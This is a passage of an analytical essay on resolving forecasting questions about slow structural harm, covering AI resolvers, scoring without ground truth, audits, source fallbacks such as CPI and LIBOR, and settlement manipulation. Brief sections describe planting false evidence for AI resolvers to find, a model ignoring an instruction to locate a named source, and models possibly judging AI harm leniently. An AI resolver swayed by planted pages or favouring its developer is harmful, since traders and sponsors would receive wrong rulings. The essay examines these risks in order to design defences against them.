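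a16z crypto adds that a model has no money on the outcome and that traders can learn its habits. "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable," the essay argues. That is a fair standard for traders, who need to know how a contract will pay out. A sponsor who wants to know whether harm occurred needs more, since a resolver that always mistakes missing evidence for a No is perfectly predictable.

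### Why clear records make AI look better

The tests mostly used questions that AI was likely to handle well. Bosse and colleagues kept 1,499 of 14,073 candidate questions. Each needed the highest rating for quality and for clarity, and an AI checker had to be "very certainly" confident that another agent could resolve it. These are good rules for building a benchmark, but they would probably remove a question about whether people had come to rely too heavily on AI for their judgments.

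Accuracy varied widely by topic, even among questions that passed simpler filters. Kota's weighted vote was right on about 93% of sports questions, 79% of political ones and 58% of questions about companies. Kota also describes a Chainlink Labs study of 1,660 Polymarket markets in which an AI resolver scored 99.7% on sports and 84.3% on politics. That study used only markets with more than $100,000 in trading, which tend to get plenty of news coverage, and didn't exclude events the model might have learned about in training.

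Each of these scores also required a reference answer. Bosse and colleagues had an expert who could check events from the previous few months. Kota relied on Kalshi's rulings. For the invented survey, the expert checking the AI in 2032 would read the same published figure of 54% as the AI.

An agent would easily find that figure and wrongly rule No, as the panel did, yet a benchmark would mark the ruling correct. It could do better if the platform also asked it to look for signs of problems with the data. It could then compare six years of methodology reports and flag that participation had fallen more in some groups than in others, though it could not tell how much the people who refused to take part knew.

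Stronger models than those in these tests are now available, and they will probably make fewer mistakes in searching and reading. Better models might also learn to annul questions more often. That would fix cases like the missing unemployment rate, where anyone who looks for the original figure can see that it is missing. It would help much less with a survey that still comes out on time.

### False and planted evidence

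People with money on a question may try to place false evidence where an AI resolver will find it. None of these studies tested how well their systems would handle such evidence. Kota warns that when several models share one search, a false page reaches all of them, and they may agree on the wrong answer with high confidence. If the page fools only some of them, the question could go to a person because the models disagree.

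a16z crypto recommends drawing on varied sources, because planting a story in a major outlet is harder than in a small one. This protects against a single false page, but less well against an error that AI rewriting has spread across many sites. If an agent can't trace a claim to its origin, it should escalate the question.

### A model frozen before the harm

a16z crypto's essay also describes a way to keep the resolver itself from changing. When someone creates a contract, they record the exact version of the model and the prompt on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. Traders can inspect both before they bet. When the contract ends, the platform runs that version with that prompt.

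For structural harm, a frozen model has the further benefit that its training ended before most of the damage. Suppose that by 2032 a false answer has spread into the reference works behind the survey's answer key. A model from 2026 might still give the original answer, which would show that the key had changed, whereas a newer model trained on the altered works might give the false one. But the frozen model, like an answer key frozen in 2026, would also contradict answers that had changed for good reasons.

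A frozen model would still search the web of 2032, and it might judge that web badly because its training data wouldn't show which newspapers had since closed or changed hands. Anyone who could run the same model privately could spend years testing misleading evidence on it. If a company hosts the model, the company may withdraw it before the question closes. Storing a model with public weights avoids the risk of withdrawal, though such a model may not be the best available.

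The comparison between Gemini and Opus shows how much a better model can matter. A model from 2032 may find archived pages and read long reports that a 2026 model would miss. A platform that wants the most accurate ruling therefore shouldn't commit to using only an old model.

It could run both models. To explain any difference between their results, it could have both re-judge the 100 reference articles from 2026, 20 of which the panel originally found seriously misleading. If the newer model rates far fewer than 20 as seriously misleading, its standard is looser. If both models flag about 20 of the old articles but disagree about the new ones, the cause may be information about recent events, true or false, in the newer model's training data. A person would then have to read the articles on which the models disagree.

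### When AI rules on harm done by AI

The company that trained a model has a financial interest in how people see AI, even though the model itself can't hold a bet. Kalshi's agent runs on Claude, so if Kalshi listed a contract about harm from Anthropic's products, Anthropic's own model would help check the ruling. Two employees would still rule on the contract, which limits the problem. A platform with fully automated resolution would have no human check.

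The studies by Bosse and colleagues, Kota, and Wen and colleagues didn't test whether models judge their developers, or AI in general, more leniently. A model might learn from its training to describe AI's effects favourably, or it might have been trained on so many warnings about AI that it infers harm from weak evidence. Either bias could arise without anyone at the developer intending it.

A platform could test for this by giving a model two versions of the same case file. In one, test scores fell after schools adopted AI tutors. In the other, the figures are identical, but the schools adopted a new textbook instead. If the question is only whether scores fell by ten points, the model should give the same ruling on both. A question about what caused the fall is harder to test this way, because a sensible judge might have different prior beliefs about tutors and textbooks.

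Using models from several companies would reduce favouritism towards any one company, but it would not remove a tendency that all the models share. Every AI developer would benefit if AI looked less harmful than it is, so people without a financial stake in the industry should make the final ruling on questions about harm from AI.

### Which cases should go to people

Kota's rule would send 53% of questions to people. At 13 minutes per referred question, a platform with 1,000 questions would need about 114 hours of human work. This may be worthwhile when a lot of money depends on the answers, but the rule would still miss cases in which all the models are confident but overlook the same gap.

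A separate rule for missing data would be more useful for structural harm. The system would escalate any question for which the agents can't produce the named source's figure for the named period, even if they all agree. All three questions that needed annulment in Bosse and colleagues' sample lacked data, so this rule could have caught them. Telling the agents to follow the rule may not work, since Gemini ignored an instruction to find the named source. Ordinary software could instead reject any ruling that doesn't include a link to the named source and a copy of the relevant passage.

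People should also check a random sample of the confident, unanimous rulings. Sampling 10% of the 474 questions that Kota's rule would leave to AI would add 47 checks and about ten hours of work. At the error rate Kota found, the sample would contain only about one mistake, so it wouldn't protect individual questions from wrong rulings. But over several years, it would show whether the error rate was rising.

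Questions about structural harm are few enough that a platform could send all of them to human reviewers. AI could still collect the documents, search for missing editions and list changes in method. As with any panel, the reviewers should rule before they see the AI's answer.

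## Scoring forecasts without an outside answer

If the survey meant to settle a question ends before 2032, even careful human reviewers may have no data to judge by. A sponsor could instead pay forecasters without a ruling, based on how their reports compare with other people's. Lehmann (2025) reviewed more than 25 such methods in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and did not yet recommend them for science, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is limited.

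### Paying people to agree

The simplest method rewards two people when their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game in which two players labelled the same image and scored if they chose the same word. This is a cheap way to label images, but it rewards players for guessing what the other will type. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player is more likely to choose that word.

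Suppose two judges decide whether harm occurred in a series of cases, half of which involve harm. Each judge is independently right 80% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If both instead copy an AI assistant that is right 60% of the time, they always agree. A sponsor who paid each judge $100 per match would therefore pay each an average of $68 per case for their own answers and $100 for the less accurate copied ones.

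Judges can end up copying the assistant without conspiring. If one judge copies it, a careful colleague will match that judge only 56% of the time, so the colleague does better by copying too. Being careful is also the better choice when the other judge is careful, as long as the extra pay outweighs the extra effort. Both arrangements are *equilibria*, meaning that neither judge can gain by changing alone.

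### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Paying judges for agreement also discourages them from reporting rare harm, even without an assistant. If harm occurs in 10% of cases, a judge who finds signs of it should expect the other judge to report harm only 38% of the time, so answering "no harm" is more likely to match.

*Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, corrects for this. The operator turns each judge's answer into a forecast of what another judge will say and scores that forecast, for instance with the Brier score. In this example, "harm" becomes a forecast that the other judge has a 38% chance of saying "harm", and "no harm" becomes a forecast of 22%. A judge who has found signs of harm expects 38%, so "harm" is their best answer if the other judge is truthful. But the operator must already know how common harm is and how accurate the judges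 are.

The judges could still improve their expected Brier score from 0.19 to 0.05 by always answering "no harm". In a 2014 experiment by Xi Alice Gao and others, which Lehmann describes, online workers playing a simple peer-prediction game soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. Workers on a flat fee were more truthful. Coordination was easy in this game because players saw the possible payments and played many rounds.

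Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, doesn't require the operator to know how common harm is. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. People are paid for accurate predictions and get a bonus if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. If the group predicts that 20% will report harm and 30% do, those who reported harm earn the bonus. People who have seen signs of harm will tend to think that others have seen them too, so they should expect reports of harm to be more common than the group predicts.

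This reasoning assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs, but Lehmann notes that starting beliefs often differ widely in real data. In a study of long-term energy prices, the rule gave high scores to some experts who predicted moderate or very large rises, but a negative score to those who predicted rises in between. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the assumptions had failed.

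Most experiments on the truth serum told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the rule. This claim seems to change behaviour. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while those who had also heard the claim said 47%. People who had to donate real money gave 44%. But this result shows the effect of the claim, which an operator could make without using the truth serum. In another of their experiments, participants saw only their running scores and gradually became less likely to say that they recognised made-up names. That is better evidence for the rule itself, though recognising names is very different from forecasting slow harm.

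### Groups that predict each other

In *reciprocal scoring*, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, the organiser divides forecasters into groups at random and pays each group's members according to how close their median forecast is to another group's median. The method assumes that the groups don't coordinate and that forecasters see the other group's median as a good guide to the truth, since individual errors partly cancel out.

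Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who each did ten forecasting tasks. According to Lehmann, it produced more accurate forecasts than simply asking people, and it did not do significantly worse than scoring against the true answers. However, the participants had to predict the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with strong records, whom the researchers scored against real outcomes. Participants could reasonably assume that those forecasts would be close to the truth, but two ordinary groups predicting each other's forecasts would have less reason to do so.

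In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and their medians were fairly similar. Nobody could observe the true effects, so the teams may have been right or may have shared the same wrong assumptions.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that also combines everyone's reports into one forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, each with some private evidence, and can see all earlier forecasts. After each report, the market closes with a small probability α. The last forecaster is the *reference agent*, whose report stands in for the missing answer. The last k forecasters, including the reference agent, receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives

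payment = r × log(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)),

where q₀ is the previous forecast, q is the forecaster's own and r is the reference agent's. *Cross-entropy* measures how badly one probability forecast matches another, and the formula gives the amount by which the forecaster reduced the mismatch with r. Suppose someone moves the market from 50% to 70%. If the reference agent ends at 80%, the payment is 0.17. If the reference agent ends at 40%, the forecaster loses 0.17. The operator can multiply these figures by any sum of money.

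The formula gives the highest score when a forecaster's report, q, equals r. Forecasters don't know r in advance, so their best report is the value they expect it to have on average. If they are honest and later forecasters believe them, that value is their own probability. Someone who puts the probability at 70% but expects further evidence to raise it to 75% should already be at 75%.

A forecaster might still raise their score by misleading the reference agent. The paper gives an example that uses a simpler version of the rule, without the comparison with q₀. The first forecaster's evidence points to 49%, although different evidence could have pointed to 99%. The second and last forecaster knows almost nothing. If the first reports 49%, the second stays close to it, and the first scores −0.693. If the first falsely reports 99%, the second believes it and ends near 99%, and the first scores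 −0.055. The false report scores better because cross-entropy is lower when two forecasts agree near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

To prevent this, the market pays people by the formula only if at least k more forecasters arrive after them. Each brings independent evidence, which together outweighs a single lie. If each later forecaster has one piece of yes-or-no evidence that is right 80% of the time, the paper's formula shows that 21 of them are enough to keep a lie's expected effect on the reference forecast below one percentage point. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, the same guarantee takes 149. These are upper limits, so fewer may be enough, but the market needs many more people when evidence is poor.

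Because closing is random, nobody knows whether they will be the reference agent. With k at 21, the operator would set α at 1/121 to pay an average of 100 people by the formula. Each forecaster would then have about a 16% chance of receiving the flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium when k is large enough. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, start from the same beliefs, and know all this about each other. Different evidence must lead to different forecasts, so that later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew. Every piece of evidence must be at least slightly informative but not conclusive. Structural harm most threatens the assumption that forecasters' evidence is independent given the true answer, so that their errors coincide only by chance.

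The market has other equilibria. Everyone could repeat one number regardless of the evidence, but then nobody after the first forecaster would improve on the previous forecast, so they would earn nothing. If each forecaster were instead compared with someone a fixed, even number of places later, forecasters could alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited payments. Comparing everyone with the same final reference agent avoids this.

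### The shared assistant again

Several later versions of peer prediction use many questions to discourage judges from giving the same answer every time. They reward two judges for agreeing on the same question and subtract how often their answers agree across different questions. Judges who always say "no harm" agree just as often across different questions, so they score zero. But judges who copy the assistant still score well, because its answers vary from question to question.

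Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, changed the comparison. Their operator also asks the assistant every question and compares judges' answers only across questions on which it gave the same answer. Within such a set, people who copied it give the same answer every time, so their agreement on any one question is unremarkable. For the two judges in the earlier example, the three rules give these average scores out of 100:

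| Payment rule | Careful judges, 80% right | Judges copying an assistant, 60% right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the same question | 68 | 100 |
| Minus agreement across different questions | 18 | 50 |
| Minus agreement across questions where the assistant gave the same answer | 17 | 0 |

Only the last rule favours the careful judges, because the operator knows what the assistant said. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that a rule based on reports alone can't guarantee that honest judgment will be rewarded most when people also share some signal that is easier to get. For example, students grading each other's essays could all grade by length or grammar. The operator can't tell careful judgments from answers based on the easier signal without knowing in advance how the careful judgments would be distributed.

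Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested their rule on human labels after replacing some workers with simulated cheats. On a set of 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, the rule scored 0.85 at separating workers from cheats, where guessing scores 0.5. Plain agreement scored 0.65 and the ordinary many-question rule scored 0.70. On three sets of labels for offensive comments, their rule beat the many-question rule by only 0.01 or 0.02.

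The simulated cheats copied a model, guessed at random or mostly gave the majority answer. People who formed their own view and then blended it with an AI answer would be harder to catch, and the researchers say detecting them may require checking many answers against the truth. The rule also weakened when the operator and the cheats used different models, though models tend to share errors. Judges who had absorbed AI systems' errors over the years would be harder still to catch, because the operator wouldn't know which answers to ask for.

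Reciprocal scoring and the Bayesian truth serum are also vulnerable to forecasters copying the assistant's answer. In reciprocal scoring, if more than half the members of each group enter the assistant's figure, it becomes the median of both groups, and the groups agree perfectly whatever the other members found. The Bayesian truth serum gives a bonus to answers that are more common than people predict, so the assistant's answer earns the bonus if people underestimate how many others copy. If everyone knows that everyone copies, it can't earn the bonus.

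In a self-resolving market, only the first person to enter the assistant's forecast can profit from it, and the operator could prevent even that by opening the market at that forecast. But the market would still penalize people who disagreed with the forecast. Suppose the market is at the assistant's 20%, and someone who has spent a week reading the original records believes the probability is 60%. If they report 60% and the reference agent returns to 20%, they lose 0.33. Someone who does no research and leaves the forecast at 20% loses nothing.

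### Does the market have an anchor?

Critics object that a market with no outside answer has nothing to anchor its price. Lehmann raises this objection to a simpler design by Ahlstrom-Vij, in which the market closes at a random time and contracts pay the closing price. He calls such a market a bubble, because traders who expect it to close at 30% will trade towards 30%, whatever they know about the question. Ahlstrom-Vij argues in defence that people generally prefer to tell the truth, so traders may expect one another to trade honestly.

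The proof by Srinivasan and colleagues is a stronger reply. Their market relies on a continuing supply of private evidence to keep forecasts tied to the truth. If each piece of evidence is independently related to the truth, a reference agent who has seen enough of it will probably be close to the truth, so predicting that agent's forecast is almost the same as predicting the answer. Forecasters must still expect others to be honest, because the market also has equilibria in which forecasters ignore their evidence.

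Structural harm could remove this anchor even if no one is dishonest. If 50 forecasters all rely on the invented survey's misleading figure of 54%, they don't have 50 independent pieces of evidence. The reference agent will be well informed about the survey but wrong about public knowledge, and the market will settle near the panel's mistaken answer. A self-resolving market doesn't need a named resolution source, but its forecasters still need sources of evidence.

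Experiments on simpler designs have given mixed results. Ahlstrom-Vij had people estimate the share of black balls in an urn and found self-resolving markets as accurate as ordinary ones. But the participants used play money, and many failed a comprehension test. Each participant also saw their own draws from the urn, which gave the market the kind of independent evidence that structural harm might remove. Slamka and colleagues, with only 78 participants, found three self-resolving designs slightly worse than an ordinary market and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment on their own market and call for tests.

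### Random audits

A sponsor who can afford to investigate a few questions properly could use *random audits*. The operator picks some questions at random, pays for an independent investigation of each, and scores the forecasts on those questions against the findings. Forecasters receive a flat fee for the other questions. As Lehmann notes, a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when verification is unlikely, because the chance of an audit scales every possible score equally.

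Audits must be frequent enough to make careful work worthwhile. Following Gao and colleagues, the minimum is

audit probability = cost of careful work / (average audit payment for careful work − average audit payment for the best answer without effort).

Suppose a judge earns $1,000 for each correct answer that is audited, audits always find the truth, and careful work takes $20 worth of the judge's time. If careful judges are right 80% of the time and the assistant is right 60% of the time, careful work earns an average of $200 more per audited question than copying the assistant, so auditing 10% of questions is enough to cover the $20. If the assistant is right 75% of the time, the difference falls to $50 and the operator must audit 40%.

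Gao and colleagues show that, under every rule they examined that pays for agreement on the unaudited questions, the operator needs at least as many audits to make honest work the best-paying arrangement as it would with a flat fee. In the example, suppose the operator pays $100 for each match and all the other judges copy the assistant. A judge who starts working carefully loses an average of $44 on every unaudited question, and the operator would have to audit each question with a probability of about 26% to make up for this.

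*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) is more favourable to peer prediction. It measures how much checking against known answers each method could replace, and argues that this could save a considerable amount when experts are expensive. Gao and colleagues count only the number of audits, not what the operator pays judges, so a sponsor with a tight budget might reasonably weigh the options differently. But the savings are worth little if judges use the same assistant and the rule pays them for repeating the assistant's mistakes.

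Gao and colleagues report that a similar audit system was effective over three years in a large university class, where students graded each other's work and teaching assistants checked some of the grades. Unlike those assistants, who could reread an essay at any time, auditors of public knowledge in 2032 would have to test people that year. A sponsor could replace the national question with 100 local ones, choose ten places at random, and send interviewers there to test a random sample of adults in person, including people who usually refuse surveys. Forecasters shouldn't learn which places the sponsor chose until they have submitted their forecasts.

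The sponsor would then have good answers for ten places and only forecasts for the other 90. Even if the forecasters' majority answer were right in all ten audits, it could still be wrong in about a quarter of the places. The audits also have to be independent of the assistant. If the auditors used the assistant to decide which survey answers were correct and repeated its mistakes, a forecaster who copied it would match every audit, while a careful forecaster would match only 56%. More audits would then strengthen the incentive to copy.

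## Writing questions that survive damaged sources

Extra audits make matters worse if the auditors repeat the forecasters' mistakes. Extra sources can also fail to help if they share the same errors. A writer who wants a question to be resolvable in 2032 has to choose sources that are unlikely to fail together, and decide in 2026 what should happen if they do.

### What a second and third source add

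A question could use three sources and follow the majority. Suppose each source detects harm 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three then detect the harm 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two detect it 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time, so the majority detects it 89.6% of the time.

Now suppose that in 30% of cases one cause, such as a lapse in government funding, stops every source from detecting harm. A single source then detects harm 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the time, and a majority of three sources detects it 0.7 × 0.896 = 62.7% of the time.

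| Sources | No shared cause | Shared cause in 10% of cases | Shared cause in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 56% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 80.6% | 62.7% |
| Majority of five | 94.2% | 84.8% | 65.9% |
| Upper limit | 100% | 90% | 70% |

If there is a 30% chance that a shared cause disables every source, the chance that at least one survives cannot exceed 70%, however many there are. A single source with only a 10% chance of being disabled by that cause has a 72% chance of surviving, after counting its other risks. A question writer with a limited budget may therefore gain more by protecting one good survey than by adding several that would fail with it.

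Requiring a majority also reduces false alarms. If each source independently reports harm wrongly 5% of the time, two or more of the three will do so 0.7% of the time. Accepting a Yes from any one of the three would raise detection to 99.2% when there is no shared cause, but would also raise the false-alarm rate to 14.3%.

The 30% is harder to estimate for structural harm, because the harm itself may cause the sources to fail together. The relevant figure is how often they would fail together if the harm had occurred, and an estimate based on their record in ordinary years could be much too low.

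### Finding what the sources share

Before choosing sources, a writer can list who pays for each one, where its raw data come from, what software processes them and who has the legal power to change or stop it. For the invented question about public knowledge, the list might look like this:

| Candidate source | Funding | Raw data | Software | Legal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National survey | Government budget | Online answers from people on the national address register | A contractor's AI marking tool | Government ministry |
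| University survey | Government grant | Home interviews, using the same register | The same marking tool | University |
| Polling company's index | Subscribers | The national survey's answers, with new weights | Its own | Company |
| Foreign institute's survey | Foreign foundation | Home interviews, using the same register | None; people mark paper forms | Foreign institute, under a local permit |

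These four candidates are much less independent than they look. The polling company's index should be dropped because it only reworks the national survey's answers. A budget dispute could stop both the national and university surveys, and a fault in the marking tool would affect both. The ministry could hamper all the remaining surveys by withholding the address register.

The sponsor can remove some of these links in 2026. It could pay the university in advance, have people mark its answers by hand and store a copy of the register abroad. The copy would miss homes built after 2026, so using it would make the sample somewhat worse in exchange for independence. The permit is harder to deal with because only the government can issue it.

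The list might take only a few days to draw up, but someone has to redo it every year or two, because the university could adopt the contractor's marking tool again in 2029 without telling the people who run the forecasting question.

### A missing or altered price index

Financial contracts have dealt with failing sources, and they involve much larger sums than prediction markets do. Two of their fallback clauses have been tested by real failures, neither of which involved AI.

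The US Treasury sells bonds whose value rises with the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) consumer price index (CPI). Under the U.S. Treasury's *31 CFR Part 356* (2020), later revisions to the index do not change the payments. If BLS moves the index to a new base year, the Treasury keeps using the old base for as long as BLS publishes it. Argentina's contract instead adjusted its benchmark.

If BLS hasn't reported a month's index by the end of the following month, a formula supplies it:

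index for month M = index for M−1 × (index for M−1 / index for M−13)^(1/12).

The formula assumes that prices rose in the missing month at their average monthly rate over the previous year. For October 2025, annual inflation of 3.0% implied a rise of about 0.25%. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* (2025) gave the resulting index value as 325.604. The Treasury will keep using that number for its payments even if the real one appears later.

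*US govt shutdown may prompt first-ever inflation bond workaround* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Star, had said this would be the first use of the clause since the bonds began in 1997, in a $2.1 trillion market. The clause worked because a date triggered it and a calculation supplied the missing number, so nobody had to judge anything. But it covered only the Treasury's own bonds. According to Mondo Visione, private inflation swaps that are not cleared through a clearing house typically use the Treasury's method, while cleared swaps have a different arrangement. Two contracts that depend on the same missing number could therefore pay out differently.

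The formula also covers longer gaps by applying the last known annual rate to every missing month, which would be risky for slow harm. If the invented survey found 60% of adults informed in 2026 and 56% in 2030, and then closed, extending the trend would give about 54% in 2032. The question would resolve No, even if the decline had sped up and the true figure was 48%.

A different rule covers an index that is still published but has become unsound. The Treasury must choose an alternative index if the Treasury Secretary judges that the CPI has been fundamentally altered, or altered by law or executive order, in a way that materially harms investors. It must also choose one if BLS discontinues the CPI. The Treasury consults BLS before choosing, and the Secretary's decision is final.

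This clause is a useful model because it covers a source that fails while still publishing, but it gives the decision to an interested party. The U.S. Treasury owes the money, and an index that understated inflation would reduce its debt. It tells investors that BLS is independent of the Treasury and that the Treasury has no control over the index, but the Treasury Secretary serves the same president who can dismiss the head of BLS. A forecasting platform that copied the clause should give the decision to someone with no stake in the answer.

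### How contracts left LIBOR

LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, estimated what large banks paid to borrow without collateral, using figures that a panel of banks submitted each working day. According to the Federal Register (2023), more than $200 trillion of contracts used the rate. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, banks did much less of this borrowing, so they had few real transactions on which to base their figures. Investigators also found that some banks had manipulated the rate, so LIBOR suffered from capture as well as thin data.

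The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervised LIBOR, supplied the trigger. Its *Announcement on future cessation and loss of representativeness of the LIBOR benchmarks* (2021) gave dates for all 35 versions of the rate, on which 26 would stop and the other nine would no longer represent the market they were meant to measure. Some of the nine might still be calculated by formula for a while to ease the transition, so a daily figure called LIBOR could still appear after the FCA had declared it unrepresentative.

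The FCA knew that its announcement would activate fallback clauses. Clifford Chance (2021), a law firm, confirmed that the announcement itself was a trigger under the standard terms for derivatives. Banks and their customers only had to see that the regulator had made the announcement, so they didn't have to agree that LIBOR had become unsound.

Many US contracts had no workable fallback, so Congress passed a law in 2022 to provide one. Under the Federal Reserve's *Regulation ZZ* (2023), anyone a contract authorised to choose a replacement could do so by a deadline. If nobody had that authority, or the person missed the deadline, the Federal Reserve's choice applied after 30 June 2023.

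The replacement was a version of SOFR, a rate calculated from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt, plus a fixed amount to make up for the usual difference from LIBOR. For three-month LIBOR, that amount was 0.26161 percentage points. If the matching version of SOFR was 4%, the borrower's new base rate was about 4.26%.

The regulation also cancelled two kinds of older fallback that relied on the failed source. One used an earlier LIBOR figure, and the other required someone to ask banks for quotes about the same kind of lending. Question writers could likewise strike out any fallback that uses the failed source's data or staff.

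| Case | Trigger | Who decides | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI missing for a month | No report by the end of the next month | Nobody; the date is enough | Last index, raised at the past year's average rate |
| CPI discontinued or harmfully altered | End of the index, or a finding that investors suffer | Treasury Secretary | An index chosen at the time |
| LIBOR in US contracts without a workable fallback | Regulator's announcement, then a fixed date | Person named in the contract, otherwise the Federal Reserve | SOFR plus a fixed amount |

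The LIBOR replacement had advantages that a forecasting question would lack. A committee selected SOFR in 2017, six years before the last dollar rates ended, and a legislature could rewrite badly drafted contracts. The regulator could also see banks leaving the panel, which is much easier to observe than a gradual change in who answers a survey.

The fixed adjustment for the usual difference between two series is the part most worth copying. Calculating that difference requires running both series side by side while the old one is still sound, so the substitute survey for the public knowledge question also has to start in 2026. It will cost money even if it is never needed. The adjustment also assumes that the gap between the two surveys stays the same, but structural harm could change it.

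### Do longer measurement windows reduce manipulation?

If a question depends on a single reading, tampering with the source for only a few seconds may be enough to change the answer. Researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University studied this problem using Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts. Each contract paid $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of five minutes was at least as high as at the start. Prices came from a data feed that combined many exchanges. Anyone holding a contract could try to move the price enough to win by trading Bitcoin just before the close.

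In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) measured the imbalance between purchases and sales on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. After the contracts launched in February 2026, the imbalance in the final ten seconds was about 50% larger than before, relative to the rest of each period. The increase was much bigger when the bet was close to even. Part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas news about Bitcoin would normally have a more lasting effect.

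The researchers then looked at the 10% of periods where the final burst of trading was largest relative to earlier trading in the same period. When traders had given one side at least a 90% chance and the burst went against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. This figure alone doesn't prove manipulation, because a large honest trade could also make the favourite lose. The results under different settlement rules are better evidence.

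| Contract | Settlement price | Extra imbalance in the final ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen-minute, October 2025 to February 2026 | Single reading | 7% |
| Five-minute, February to April 2026 | Single reading | 50% |
| Five-minute, May to August 2026 | Single reading | 30% |
| Five-minute, August to October 2026 | 60-second average | 13% |

The fifteen-minute contract used the same data feed but showed no detectable effect on prices. Dai and colleagues explain that Bitcoin's price usually moves further from the starting price over a longer period, so a push of a given size decides the outcome less often.

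In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on a 60-second average, so a push in the last ten seconds could move the settlement price only a sixth as far. The extra trading in close contests then disappeared. Real news would have arrived under either rule, so the drop strongly suggests that people had been trading to influence the settlement. The researchers found little sign that traders spread their pushes over the whole minute instead.

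The researchers also followed 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in the suspicious periods during the 79 days before the change. In the 79 days after it, the same accounts made $8,000 in such periods. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers had picked accounts that made money, and some had surely been lucky. Bloomberg had also reported on the study in July, which may have scared some of the traders off, and only 323 of the accounts were still trading. But luck and publicity would not explain why large bursts of trading stopped changing who won.

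Longer windows help against someone who can influence a source only briefly. For the invented survey, a question could average three yearly editions, so a six-point error in one would shift the result by only two points. Averaging would not help against a captured agency like INDEC.

Averaging over three years also understates slow change. If the true share falls by two points a year, from 60% in 2026 to 48% in 2032, the average for 2030 to 2032 is 50%. The measured fall is then ten points instead of 12, and only just reaches the threshold. Averaging 2031 to 2033 avoids this but delays the ruling by a year.

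### Evidence to collect before anything fails

A resolver in 2032 can only re-examine data that someone kept. For the public knowledge survey, an *archive* would hold the individual answers, the sampling method, the answer key with the evidence for each entry, and the marking software. With these, the resolver could mark both years' answers with both the 2026 and 2032 keys. If scores fell 12 points under the 2026 key and six under the 2032 key, the change of key would account for half of the 12-point fall, and the resolver could examine the entries that had changed.

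Storing the archive would be cheap, but protecting respondents' privacy and keeping the questions secret would be harder. Individual answers can identify people, and if the questions leak, AI systems will learn them and respondents can look them up. The archive would need at least two copies under different legal control, with a public digital fingerprint of each file so that anyone could detect a later change. It could also include a stored AI model, which would have the same limits as any frozen resolver.

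*Physical evidence* is harder to alter in bulk. Printed reference works from 2026 would show what experts accepted then, and signed paper answer sheets would show that somebody sat the test. But printed works go out of date, as any frozen key does, and paper forms cost more to collect and mark. *Foreign evidence* doesn't depend on domestic budgets and isn't subject to domestic political pressure. A foreign institute could run the interviews, though its staff, like foreign judges, might know the country less well.

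*Interim rulings* record the answer while the sources still work. A resolver could rule in 2029 on whether the share had already fallen by five points. With 1,000 respondents in each year, a true fall of six points would produce a Yes only about two-thirds of the time, or about 82% of the time with 4,000. An interim Yes shouldn't settle the 2032 question, because people might recover what they had lost, but the ruling would give the final resolver a dated measurement from before any later damage to the sources.

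Evidence also arrives late. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, which summarises rulings by UMA's voters, describes two ways to treat delays. An earthquake contract could stay open for a week after its deadline while the US Geological Survey updated its list, and after that the voters could use another credible source. An executive order contract resolved No if the order didn't appear in the Federal Register by noon the next day, even if the president had signed it. The earthquake rule is much better for structural harm, since it doesn't treat a late record as proof that nothing happened.

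A *right to reopen* a ruling helps when the evidence turns out to be false. According to the Polymarket Guide, voters can ignore data from a source they suspect of being hacked, but a ruling that was valid when someone proposed it can stand even if later information contradicts it. As the Myrnohrad map shows, this protection works only if somebody notices the tampering before the money is paid out.

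Traders reasonably want a final result, and a platform can't easily recover money from anonymous accounts. One compromise is two rulings. The first settles payments and becomes final after a short delay. The second goes into the public record, and a new panel can change it within two years if fresh evidence shows that someone altered the data. Forecasters' track records would be based on the second ruling. A forecaster could therefore be paid for a Yes that is later scored as a No, which would annoy people but keep a known error out of the research record.

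### Asking about the harm and the source together

A question writer could add a companion question about the soundness of the public knowledge survey, such as whether in 2032 it will pass a list of published tests with thresholds that its staff can't relax. The companion question needs a different resolver, because one compromised panel could otherwise spoil both answers.

Separate forecasts for harm and source failure still leave out how the two are connected. Suppose two forecasters both put the probability of harm at 50% and the probability that the survey fails its tests at 30%. Their *joint probabilities*, which cover each combination, could be very different:

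| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, survey sound | 35% | 22% |
| Harm, survey fails | 15% | 28% |
| No harm, survey sound | 35% | 48% |
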